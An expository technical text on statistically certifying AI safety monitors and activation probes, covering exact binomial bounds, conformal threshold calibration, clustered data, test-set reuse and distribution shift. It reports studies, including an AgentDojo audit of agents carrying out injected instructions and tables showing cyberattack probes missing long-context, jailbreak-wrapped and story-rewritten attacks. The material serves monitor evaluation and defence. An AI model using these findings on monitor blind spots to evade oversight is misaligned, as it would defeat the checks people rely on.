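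The exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, uses the distribution of the count itself. The probability of k or fewer errors is

Bin(k, n, r) = sum over i from 0 to k of (n choose i) rⁱ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

and the bound is the largest r for which this probability is at least δ. At any higher error rate, so few errors would occur with a probability below δ. For the invented test with the threshold at 0.8, the two methods give these upper bounds at 95% confidence:

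| Error rate | Observed | Hoeffding | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| False-positive rate | 9 of 900 (1%) | 5.1% | 1.7% |
| Miss rate | 20 of 100 (20%) | 32% | 28% |

The exact bound needs no further assumptions, and a computer can calculate it instantly. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) say in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* that researchers should always use it when the loss is 0 or 1. Langford (2005) argued that researchers should routinely report classification results with a test bound of this kind.

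If a probe makes 500 errors on 10,000 held-out examples, the exact upper bound on its true error rate is 5.4%. For a linear probe with one bit per weight and the same error rate on 10,000 training examples, the bound was 37%.

If the team tries 192 combinations of layer and pooling rule on the same test set and keeps the best, it has to divide δ by 192 for the guarantee to hold for the selected probe. It can avoid this correction by choosing the combination on one held-out set and certifying the probe on another.

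### When the test finds no errors

With no errors, the binomial probability reduces to (1 − r)ⁿ. To certify an error rate of at most α, the team needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, certifying an error rate of at most 5% takes 59 cases without an error, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. In general, n cases without an error certify a rate of about 3/n. Any error raises these numbers, so certifying 1% takes 473 cases if one is an error and 628 if two are. Selecting the best of 192 probes on the test set raises the number of error-free cases needed for 1% from 299 to 822.

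A probe can also fail such a test when its true error rate is well below the limit. A probe with a true rate of 0.5%, half of what the team wants to certify, completes 299 cases without an error only 22% of the time. After a single error, the team may be tempted to collect another 174 cases and apply the rule for 473. If it always does so, a probe with a true rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows. The team must fix n in advance or use a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

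### Why overall risk is the wrong target

A monitor that never raises an alarm already had the lower overall risk when one prompt in a thousand was harmful, and the problem gets worse as harm gets rarer. If one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, the silent monitor's risk is 0.001%. In ten million prompts, of which 100 are harmful, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate raises about 100,000 false alarms and 90 true ones. Its risk is about 1%, a thousand times that of the silent monitor.

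Overall risk weights the error rate on each class by that class's share of the data. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, point out that these weights need not match what users care about. One of their simulations draws scores for the two classes from normal distributions with means 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1. If these are a monitor's scores for harmless and harmful prompts, its AUROC is 0.92. If one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, the threshold that minimises overall risk is about 6.8, and the monitor catches roughly one harmful prompt in a million.

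To have 95% confidence that separate certificates for the two error rates both hold, the team can allow each a 2.5% chance of failure. Certifying that each rate is below 1% then requires 368 cases of each kind with no errors, instead of 299.

At this base rate almost all traffic is harmless, so the team can estimate the false-positive rate by running the monitor on ordinary prompts and reviewing only the alarms. The miss rate is harder to estimate because misses are among the prompts that raised no alarm. Reviewers would have to read about 30 million randomly sampled prompts to find 299 harmful ones. They cannot use the monitor to narrow the search, because that would leave out the harmful prompts it misses.

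The table shows how the number of harmful cases limits the certificate for the miss rate, with upper bounds at 95% confidence.

| Harmful test cases | Bound with no misses | Bound with 10% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 11.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 10.5% |

In practice, developers write harmful prompts themselves, generate them with a model, or hire people to attack the system. This gives them enough cases, but the certificate covers only the distribution that produced those prompts.

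Tong and colleagues give a real example of a rare class from a project that forecasts state-led mass killings. Of 6,365 observations, 60 preceded a mass killing, and their method sets aside half of the rare cases to choose the threshold. For the best of three classifiers, they suggest 20% as a reasonable limit on the miss rate at 90% confidence, if users can tolerate false alarms on up to 40% of the other cases.

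### Calibrating a threshold

So far, we have assumed that the threshold was fixed before the test. Suppose an operator instead wants the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1%, and sorts 1,000 harmless calibration prompts by score to find it.

The obvious way to aim for a 1% false-positive rate is to allow alarms on 1% of the harmless prompts in the sample, or ten out of 1,000. Tong and colleagues tested this method, with a target of 5%, on 1,000 simulated datasets. Only about half of the resulting thresholds had an actual false-positive rate below the target, and cross-validation did no better. The operator chooses the threshold to meet the target on one sample, and in about half of samples the measured false-positive rate is lower than the actual rate.

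#### A guarantee on average

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, makes a small correction. For the false-positive rate it works as follows:

1. For each candidate threshold τ, count the calibration prompts that would raise an alarm. Call the number k.
2. Add one to the count, as if the next harmless prompt were certain to raise an alarm, and divide by n + 1.
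3. Choose the lowest τ for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

With n = 1,000 and α = 1%, k can be at most 9, so the operator puts τ just above the tenth-highest calibration score. If the 1,000 calibration scores and the score of a new harmless prompt are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, and the probability of that is 10/1,001, just under 1%.

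This probability is an average over calibration sets as well as new prompts. The threshold from any single calibration set may have a higher or lower true false-positive rate. In this example, the true rate exceeds 1% for about 46% of calibration sets and exceeds about 1.6% for one in twenty. Angelopoulos and colleagues saw a similar spread when they calibrated a model that outlines polyps in medical images, with a target of missing 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the measured rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so individual splits often exceeded 10%.

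#### A guarantee for most calibration sets

An operator who will calibrate once and deploy the result probably wants more than a good average. The alternative is to require that the true false-positive rate be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. Tong and colleagues do this within Neyman–Pearson classification, which puts a limit on one error rate and minimises the other subject to that limit. The operator allows the largest number of calibration alarms k for which

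Bin(k, n, α) ≤ δ.

For n = 1,000, α = 1% and δ = 5%, k is 4. The three rules compare as follows, assuming independent prompts and no tied scores.

| Rule | Calibration alarms allowed | Average true false-positive rate | Chance that it exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate at most 1% | 10 | 1.1% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.0% | 46% |
| High-probability rule | 4 | 0.5% | 3% |

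Bates and colleagues explain why the operator needs no statistical correction for having looked at every possible threshold. Let τ* be the threshold at which the true false-positive rate is exactly 1%. The rule fails only if it selects a threshold below τ*. Raising a threshold never adds alarms, so in that case τ* would also have produced at most four alarms on the calibration set, and the probability of that is below 5%. The argument depends only on the number of alarms at τ*, and the operator does not need to know the value of τ*.

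The stricter guarantee reduces detection. With normally distributed scores whose means are two standard deviations apart, lowering the average false-positive rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces the detection rate from 37% to 28%. With 10,000 calibration prompts, the high-probability rule allows 83 alarms and the detection rate rises to about 35%. Even with that many prompts, some uncertainty remains at very low false-positive rates. For 10,000 calibration scores and a nominal rate of 0.1%, *FARE* (2026), a method for checking which image generator produced an image, gives a true rate between 0.048% and 0.171% for 95% of calibration sets.

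The zero-error rule also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. If n is below ln δ / ln(1 − α), even a threshold above every calibration score cannot be certified. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) had 150 normal cases, enough to certify a false-positive rate of 2% at 95% confidence but not 1%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applies the same rule to activation probes and notes that the 59 harmless cases needed to certify a 5% rate provide no information about detection. Gao also notes that the high-probability guarantee requires more than exchangeability without independence.

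#### Losses that go up and down

Both methods need a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. The false-positive rate can only fall and the miss rate can only rise, so an operator can calibrate either one. Overall risk adds the two, so it may rise over some thresholds and fall over others, which is another reason not to use it as a target. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can move in both directions, the true risk at the selected threshold can be almost as high as the maximum possible loss.

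Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, bound how far the expected risk can exceed its target when the operator chooses from a fixed list of m thresholds. If the last threshold on the list is known to be safe, the excess with n calibration cases is at most of order √(ln m/n). For 100 thresholds, the bound is 5.6 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.8 points with 10,000. An excess of that size may be acceptable for a target of 20% but is far too large for a target of 1%.

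#### Wrong labels and calibrated probabilities

Harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless push the threshold up. If ten of the 1,000 calibration prompts are really harmful and the probe gives all ten very high scores, the rule that allows four alarms has to put τ above six of them. The limit on false positives still holds, but the monitor misses more harmful prompts than it needs to. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) corrects for this by choosing a lower threshold, which requires some knowledge of how often the labels are wrong.

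Calibrating probabilities means adjusting scores so that, for example, 70% of the cases scored 0.7 have the property. It is not a substitute for calibrating a threshold. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a verifier that estimates the probability that an AI agent's task will succeed. The verifier correctly assigns a probability of 0.005 to 99% of tasks and 0.5 to the rest. An operator who wants to flag at most 1% of successful tasks might flag everything scored at or below 0.01. But so many tasks score 0.005 that they include about half of all successful tasks, and the false-alarm rate is about 50%.

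### Monitoring an output as it unfolds

A monitor often has to decide while the model is still writing. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single calibrated threshold is good enough for this. After each step, a verifier estimates the probability that the output is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the estimate falls below the threshold. A false alarm at any step counts as one false alarm for the whole output, so calibration uses only the lowest estimate in each safe output, and the methods above apply unchanged. The paper tests conformal risk control and a high-probability version whose bound is slightly looser than the exact binomial one.

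The main competitor was e-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, which uses the whole history of scores. At each step, it divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in a failing task by the probability of seeing them in a successful one. If this ratio were exact, the probability that it ever reached 1/α during a successful task would be at most α, however long the task ran. In practice, classifiers have to estimate the ratio from data, so this guarantee no longer applies. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which records the highest ratio in each successful calibration task and sets the threshold with the high-probability rule.

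Schirmer and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. They also tested them on two datasets of harmful interactions. The simple thresholds kept false alarms within the target in every test. E-valuator did too, except that the version using the theoretical limit of 1/α exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. On mathematics, the high-probability threshold and the calibrated e-valuator detected similar shares of wrong solutions. The simple thresholds detected more harmful interactions in one of the harm datasets, and e-valuator detected more in the other. The simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong solution.

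Sadhuka and colleagues had judged simple thresholds less favorably. Across six datasets, e-valuator had the highest detection rate of the methods that kept to the false-alarm target. On the question-answering dataset HotpotQA, with 40% false alarms allowed, it detected 78% of failures, while a calibrated threshold on the raw score detected 36%. But that threshold produced only 12% false alarms, far below the limit, possibly because the verifier was a language model that stated its probability as text. Such a model may repeat a few round numbers, and a threshold cannot separate tied scores. The two papers also differ on which method is faster, though Schirmer and colleagues average the delay only over the failures that each method detected, which makes a method look slower if it also catches difficult cases late.

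It seems that a single threshold is a reasonable default when the score is fine-grained, and that using the history can help a lot when it is not. Neither paper tested an activation probe. Most of the signals that Schirmer and colleagues used came from external verifiers, which are separate models that read the output. The exception was the probability that the generating model assigned to its own tokens, which takes almost no compute to obtain. With a target of about 30% false alarms on Mistral's solutions, monitors using this signal detected around half of the wrong solutions, while those using the external verifier detected more than 90%. The guarantee on false alarms would hold for a probe's scores too, but these detection rates might not.

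Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated the miss rate, using only unsafe outputs. The miss rate stayed within its target, but the false-alarm rate was high when that target was low. They write that no existing monitoring tool for language models, including e-valuator, offers a guarantee on misses. But Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can get one by swapping success and failure in their test. The swapped test looks for evidence that a task will succeed, so it would flag a task only at the end, if no such evidence had appeared, and would give no early warning.

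### What calibration leaves to the score

Calibration fixes a probe's false-positive rate, but its miss rate depends on how well its score separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a probe whose normally distributed scores have means two standard deviations apart detects 37% of harmful prompts. If the means are one standard deviation apart, it detects 9%, and if the score is pure noise, it detects 1%. All three probes can have the same false-positive guarantee. Tong and colleagues state that no result about the lowest achievable miss rate is possible without assumptions about the data.

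Better inequalities help only a little. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied language models that may withhold an answer when a confidence score is low, and tried to certify the error rate of the answers the models gave. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 at strict targets, a bound that uses the observed variance certified 72, and a more elaborate bound based on betting certified 80. Most of the failures occurred because the models were wrong too often. A model that errs on 24% of questions must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to meet a 10% target, even if the score ranks them perfectly.

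An operator who sets limits on both error rates may find that no threshold meets both. If scores for harmless and harmful prompts are normally distributed with equal spread, a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10% require means 3.6 standard deviations apart, or an AUROC of about 0.995. To check whether a probe meets both limits, the operator can set τ on harmless calibration prompts and then count misses on a separate set of harmful ones. Because the harmful prompts weren't used to choose τ, the exact binomial bound applies to their miss rate without correction. If the miss rate is too high, the operator needs a better probe or has to accept more false alarms.

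## What if the examples are not independent?

In every bound so far, n counts independent examples, but monitoring datasets often have far fewer independent examples than rows. One conversation supplies hundreds of tokens, and a probe that does poorly on its topic will probably be wrong on many of them. A red team may write ten templates and make a hundred prompts from each by changing the chemical, or an agent may attempt one task dozens of times. A probe tends to get the rows in such a group right or wrong together, so each extra row adds less information about new conversations, templates or tasks than an independent example would.

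### What a cluster of examples is worth

Statisticians call such a group a cluster. They measure the dependence inside it with the intra-cluster correlation r, which for a probe is the correlation between its errors on two examples from the same cluster. When r is 0, an error on one example makes an error on the other no more likely, and when r is 1, the probe gets each cluster entirely right or entirely wrong.

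Suppose n examples fall into clusters of m, and let v be the variance of a single error (1 if the probe is wrong, 0 if it is right). The variance of the total number of errors contains v once for each example and rv once for each ordered pair of examples in the same cluster, of which there are n(m − 1). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed error rate:

(v/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, and n divided by it is the effective sample size. For 10,000 token rows from 200 conversations, with 50 tokens each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the rows are equivalent to about 392 independent examples. Labelling another 50 tokens in every conversation raises the effective sample size to only 396, and the limit is 200/0.5 = 400 however many tokens are labelled. Spreading the original 10,000 rows evenly over 400 conversations would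 raise it to 769. If clusters differ in size, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the mean size for m when sizes vary little, or the largest size to be cautious.

According to the same article, most correlations in practice fall between 0 and 0.2. Repeated attempts by AI agents seem to be much more strongly correlated. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times on each question. They measured correlations in success of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require reasoning and tools, and 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval. With a correlation of 0.30, 64 attempts at one task are equivalent to 3.2 independent attempts; with 0.77, they are equivalent to 1.3. These correlations are for the agents' success, not a probe's errors, so a team would have to estimate r for its own monitor.

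The design effect corrects a variance, which is not enough for a certificate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls putting the effective sample size into a binomial bound a heuristic, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own error rate drawn from a beta distribution. Zhang and Amini (2022), in *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence*, describe an inequality due to Janson that needs neither a model nor a value of r. It works by sorting the examples into groups so that no two examples in a group depend on each other. With 50 tokens per conversation, 50 groups are enough, each with one token from every conversation. Hoeffding's inequality then holds with n divided by 50, which is the number of conversations. For 10,000 tokens, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.2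 if all the tokens were independent.

The choice of assumption matters just as much when the test finds no errors. For a clean test on all 10,000 tokens, the 95% upper bounds on the token error rate are:

| Assumption | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 tokens are independent | 0.03% |
| r = 0.5, with a beta-binomial model | 0.33% |
| The tokens are worth 392 independent examples | 0.76% |
| Only the conversations are independent | 1.5% |

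The last bound in the table comes from counting conversations. If 200 conversations contain no errors, at most 1.5% of all conversations contain one, and if conversations are equally long, at most 1.5% of tokens are wrong. This bound is fifty times the naive one, but it is the only one in the table that a team can defend without knowing how errors cluster.

Standard errors can also account for clusters. The method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) estimates the dependence from the scores. It multiplies the deviations from the mean for each pair of scores in a cluster, then adds up the products. This works less well on small datasets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested several kinds of interval on simulated clustered data, and only the intervals from a Bayesian model with explicit clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

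Published results do not always give enough information to make any of these corrections. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. That implies a rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is more relevant to them. Readers cannot calculate that rate, because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

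Synthetic data can reduce a whole dataset to one cluster. If a team generates all its harmful prompts with one language model, a certificate computed from independent samples is valid for that model's prompts. For a claim about harmful prompts in general, the samples are all related because they share a generator. By the formula above, even a correlation of 0.01 would make any number of them worth at most 100 independent examples. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives a condition for extending such a certificate to real data. If no event's probability differs by more than τ between the generated and real distributions, the overall error rate differs by at most τ. Establishing τ is a separate problem that may take many samples. τ also has to be tiny to help with the miss rate. If 1% of real prompts are harmful, a τ of 1% allows all of them to differ from the generated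 ones.

### Clusters split between training and test

A random split of rows can put part of a cluster in the training set and the rest in the test set. A probe can then do well on the test by recognising the cluster, so its score overstates how well it will do on new clusters.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured the effect on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. Their probe, a small neural network, used a Llama model's activations to predict whether its answer was correct. AUROC was 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 (0.730 in the paper's text) when all questions about one person stayed on the same side of the split. For probes on Mistral and Qwen models, AUROC fell by 0.19 and 0.15. The two evaluations also differed in how they averaged over splits, so the shared names may not account for the whole drop.

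Clusters can be hard to see in the text. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), averaging activations over short or templated responses produced nearly or exactly identical vectors, some of which ended up in both the training and test sets. Leakage can also make a probe look worse than it is. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of near-identical prompts with opposite labels. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, when each pair was divided between training and test, and 56% when pairs were kept together. A team that chose its layer using the leaky split could easily have chosen the wrong one.

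Sources shared between training and test data don't always affect the results. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), 68% of test cases shared a source rule with the training data, but removing them barely changed AUROC, from 0.956 to 0.962. In one legal domain, however, AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731, though only 31 cases remained there. Splitting by cluster takes little effort and avoids having to guess whether shared sources matter.

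### How many chances an alarm has

Dependence also affects what the false-positive rate means. Suppose a probe has a 5% false-positive rate each time it scores a step, and a harmless task has ten steps. If the false alarms are independent, the probability of at least one during the task is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%.

If a probe raises an alarm on 5% of steps and the steps are independent, it raises at least one alarm in 64.2% of twenty-step tasks. Without independence, the rate for ten-step tasks can be anywhere between 5% and 50%. It is 5% if alarms always occur on all ten steps or on none, and 50% if no two ever occur in the same task. A team therefore cannot calculate the rate per task from the rate per step alone, even if it has measured the rate per step perfectly.

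Calibrating on the alarm unit accounts for any dependence within a task, but a task with a thousand steps then provides one calibration score instead of a thousand. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated this way by using only the most suspicious score in each output.

### An audit of four monitors

Gao applied this approach to activation probes in four settings. For each independent unit, such as a request or a task, the calibration score is the highest score among its harmless attempts. Gao sets the threshold with the high-probability rule from threshold calibration, written in terms of ranks. The monitor raises an alarm only for scores strictly above the r-th highest of the m calibration scores. The true false-positive rate at that threshold varies between calibration sets according to a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, and Gao picks the largest r for which the 95th percentile of this distribution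 is no higher than the target rate. Tied scores can only make the rule more cautious. If no rank qualifies, the monitor raises no alarms and Gao reports an abstention.

The settings differ in what the probe predicts:

- **Models Under Pressure**, the dataset of McKenzie and colleagues: whether an input is high-stakes.
- **LASR**: whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, before it writes anything.
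- **AgentDojo**: whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent that has just read a malicious instruction in a tool's output will carry it out. Each case has ten attempts.
- **ST-WebAgentBench**: whether a web agent will fail its task, with a score before every browser action.

The table gives results for the probes alone. "Units" are independent harmless calibration units. Each pair of percentages gives the false-positive rate and then the detection rate on test data.

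| Setting | Units | AUROC | At the 5% target | At the 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| AgentDojo, mean over tokens | 100 | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | abstained | abstained |

In the first two settings, the false-positive guarantee held and the probes were useful. Combining them with text-only monitors raised detection at the 5% target from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR, but no monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required at both targets. Some LASR test requests also appeared in the training data, but removing them barely changed the probe's detection rate.

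Results on AgentDojo were worse. At the 5% false-alarm target, the probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The small sample doesn't explain this, since zero out of 38 implies a detection rate of at most 7.6% at 95% confidence. At the 10% target, the last-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%), and combining it with the text monitor gave 15 (20.0%). If calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. The likely explanation is that the two sets of tasks differed, even though the model, the probe and the attack were the same.

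The results also depend heavily on treating ten attempts as one unit. When Gao recalibrated for a single attempt per case, the combined monitor's detection rate at the 10% target ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used.

On ST-WebAgentBench, the test set alone had 2,237 scored steps, but the calibration set had only 23 independent harmless units. That is too few for a finite threshold, which needs 29 units for the 10% target and 59 for the 5% target. A team that treated steps as independent would have computed a finite threshold and believed it had a guarantee.

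Gao acknowledges several limits to these results. The two agent tests each used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and both fell slightly short of the minimum number of test cases Gao had set in advance. The AgentDojo test covered a single attack. For the other two settings, Gao had seen earlier results on the benchmarks before fixing the analysis. The settings are not a random sample of tasks, so the results cannot be used to estimate how often probes fail in deployment. The audit did not measure the cost of reviewing alarms or test adaptive attacks.

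### Trying many probes

Gao also trained a LASR probe for false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its detection rate at the 10% target rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% target reduced detection from 72% to 57%. Gao calls the experiment exploratory because the test results were already known, and someone who keeps trying variants on a known test set will eventually find one that looks better by luck.

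For a fixed list of variants, dividing δ by their number is enough, as with the 192 combinations of layer and pooling rule. This correction relies on the union bound: the probability that at least one certificate fails is at most the sum of their separate failure probabilities. For 400 combinations of layer and training setting, 1,000 independent test examples and δ = 0.05, it adds ln 400 to the formula for the margin of error:

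ε = √((ln 400 + ln 20)/(2 × 1,000)) = 0.067.

The margin for the chosen probe is therefore 6.7 points, compared with 3.9 for a single probe. The extra 2.8 points are needed because the best of 400 probes can score above chance by luck. If all 400 were guessing independently at a task with two equally common labels, the best would typically score about 55%, and subtracting 3.9 points would still leave it above chance.

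The union bound is valid even if the probes are similar, as probes on neighbouring layers usually are. Using 500 of the examples to choose a probe and the other 500 to certify it gives a slightly smaller margin of 5.5 points.

### Reusing a test set

The correction for 400 probes assumes that the team could have listed them all before seeing any results. In practice, researchers look at a score, change the training data or the pooling rule, and test again. Each new probe then depends on the test set through the earlier scores, so the number of probes tested no longer measures how many the team could have chosen.

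Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how much reusing a test set can inflate measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples with 10,000 random features and random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They kept the features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then built a linear classifier from the 500 with the strongest training correlations. Its test accuracy was over 63%. The ordinary margin for one classifier on 10,000 examples is 1.2 points, but the error here was 13 points, even though the classifier had been tested only once. A team that uses its test set to decide which coordinates of an activation to keep is doing much the same thing.

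One fix is to count the possible sequences of test results instead of the probes. If the training data and any random choices are fixed, the team's next probe depends on the test set only through the results the team has already received. There are then at most as many possible next probes as possible sequences of results, and the union bound applies to those probes. An exact accuracy on 1,000 examples has 1,001 possible values, so after the team has seen 20 exact accuracies, the margin for the final probe is 27 points. If the team learns only whether each of the 20 probes passed, there are 2²⁰ possible sequences and the margin is 9.2 points.

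There are even fewer possible records when failures are rare, and Dwork and colleagues use this in their SparseValidate algorithm, which returns only pass or fail and stops after a set number of failures. For 100 checks with at most two failures, there are 5,051 possible records, which gives a margin of 7.6 points. Without the limit on failures, the margin would be 19 points.

Their other algorithm, Thresholdout, can return numerical estimates. It compares a probe's average result on the training set with its result on the test set. If the difference is below a slightly randomised threshold, it returns only the training result. Otherwise, it returns the test result with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before it stops answering. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any answer can depend on a single example. In the random-label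 experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting and reported accuracies within about four points of the true values.

The proof requires far more data than the experiment used. For 400 queries, a tolerance of five points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 6.4 million test examples. Dwork and colleagues say they used less noise than the proof requires and that the theoretical values are not meant for direct use. Thresholdout may therefore be a sensible precaution for a probe team with a few thousand labels, but it would not give them a statistical guarantee.

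A simpler option is a sealed test set, which the team opens only once and only for the finished monitor. The margin on 1,000 examples is then 3.9 points no matter how many probes the team tried on other data. *ProxyGuard* (2026) requires this separation for its own audits and also rules out using the audit data to decide which requirements the system must meet. Gao's AgentDojo test similarly allowed each test case to be used only once and kept failed runs in the record. Once someone has used a sealed set's results to improve the probe, the next version needs new labelled examples. The set must also be separate from the other data by conversation, template or task, or it will leak in the ways described above.

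### Labels from another model

Many teams use a language model to label their examples because human labels are expensive. If they fix the model beforehand and it labels each example separately, the labelled examples can still be independent.

Independence fails if the team adjusts the judge's prompt or weights using the certification examples, because each label then depends on all the others. The same can happen if the judge sees a batch of examples at once and grades them relative to one another. According to *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a system can appear certified while violating its safety constraints when learned evaluators or inferred feedback introduce this kind of dependence. A larger sample doesn't help, because the same judge produces the extra labels.

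A probe and a judge may also make the same mistakes, especially if the probe learned from the judge's labels. If both are wrong on exactly the same 5% of prompts, they never disagree, and the observed error rate is zero. The probe's true error rate is still at most the disagreement rate plus the judge's error rate, but the team has to measure the judge's errors against human labels on a random sample. Suppose a probe disagrees with the judge on 29 of 1,000 prompts, and people find the judge wrong on 10 of another 200. Exact binomial bounds, each with a 2.5% chance of failure, put the disagreement rate at no more than 4.1% and the judge's error rate at no more than 9.0%, so the probe's true error rate is at most about 13%. Most of that comes from the 9.0% bound, which rests on only 200 human labels, so labelling more prompts with the judge would hardly reduce the total. The people may share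 a bias too, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which certifies language models with imperfect judges, warns that any bias in the human annotations carries over into the certificate.

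## How far does a guarantee carry to new inputs?

The certificates so far assume that the test examples and the deployed cases come from the same distribution. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. For example, a team may train a probe on short prompts and then find users pasting in whole codebases, or train it on model-written prompts and then run it on prompts from people. Several recent studies measured how well probes perform under shift. Theory can also bound how much their performance drops if the team knows something about how far the new distribution is from the old one.

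### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then set each probe's threshold using only short prompts and kept it fixed for every test. The test data also included kinds of input that were in neither the training data nor the threshold data: attacks embedded in very long prompts full of source code, attacks wrapped in known jailbreaks, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The table gives error rates for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

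| Test data | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Windowed attention probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False positives* | | | | |
| Short harmless prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Misses* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
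| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The mean linear probe missed almost every long attack because it averages scores over all tokens. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each while the rest score −1 each. The mean is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, but in a prompt this long the request still gets too little weight.

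Taking the highest token score instead of the average solves this problem but causes false alarms on long harmless prompts, because any one of their hundreds of thousands of tokens can trigger an alarm. One such probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the windowed probe takes an attention-weighted average within each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest of these averages. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, cutting its misses on long attacks from 88% to 1.3% with a false positive rate of 1.2%, but training took 22 times as much compute.

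Kramár and colleagues compared thirteen probes on these test sets before choosing the windowed one for further experiments, so its 3.0% is probably slightly too low, but that can't explain a drop from 99%. The new design mainly fixed the shift it was designed for. It still missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and a quarter of the multi-turn attacks even though the training data included some.

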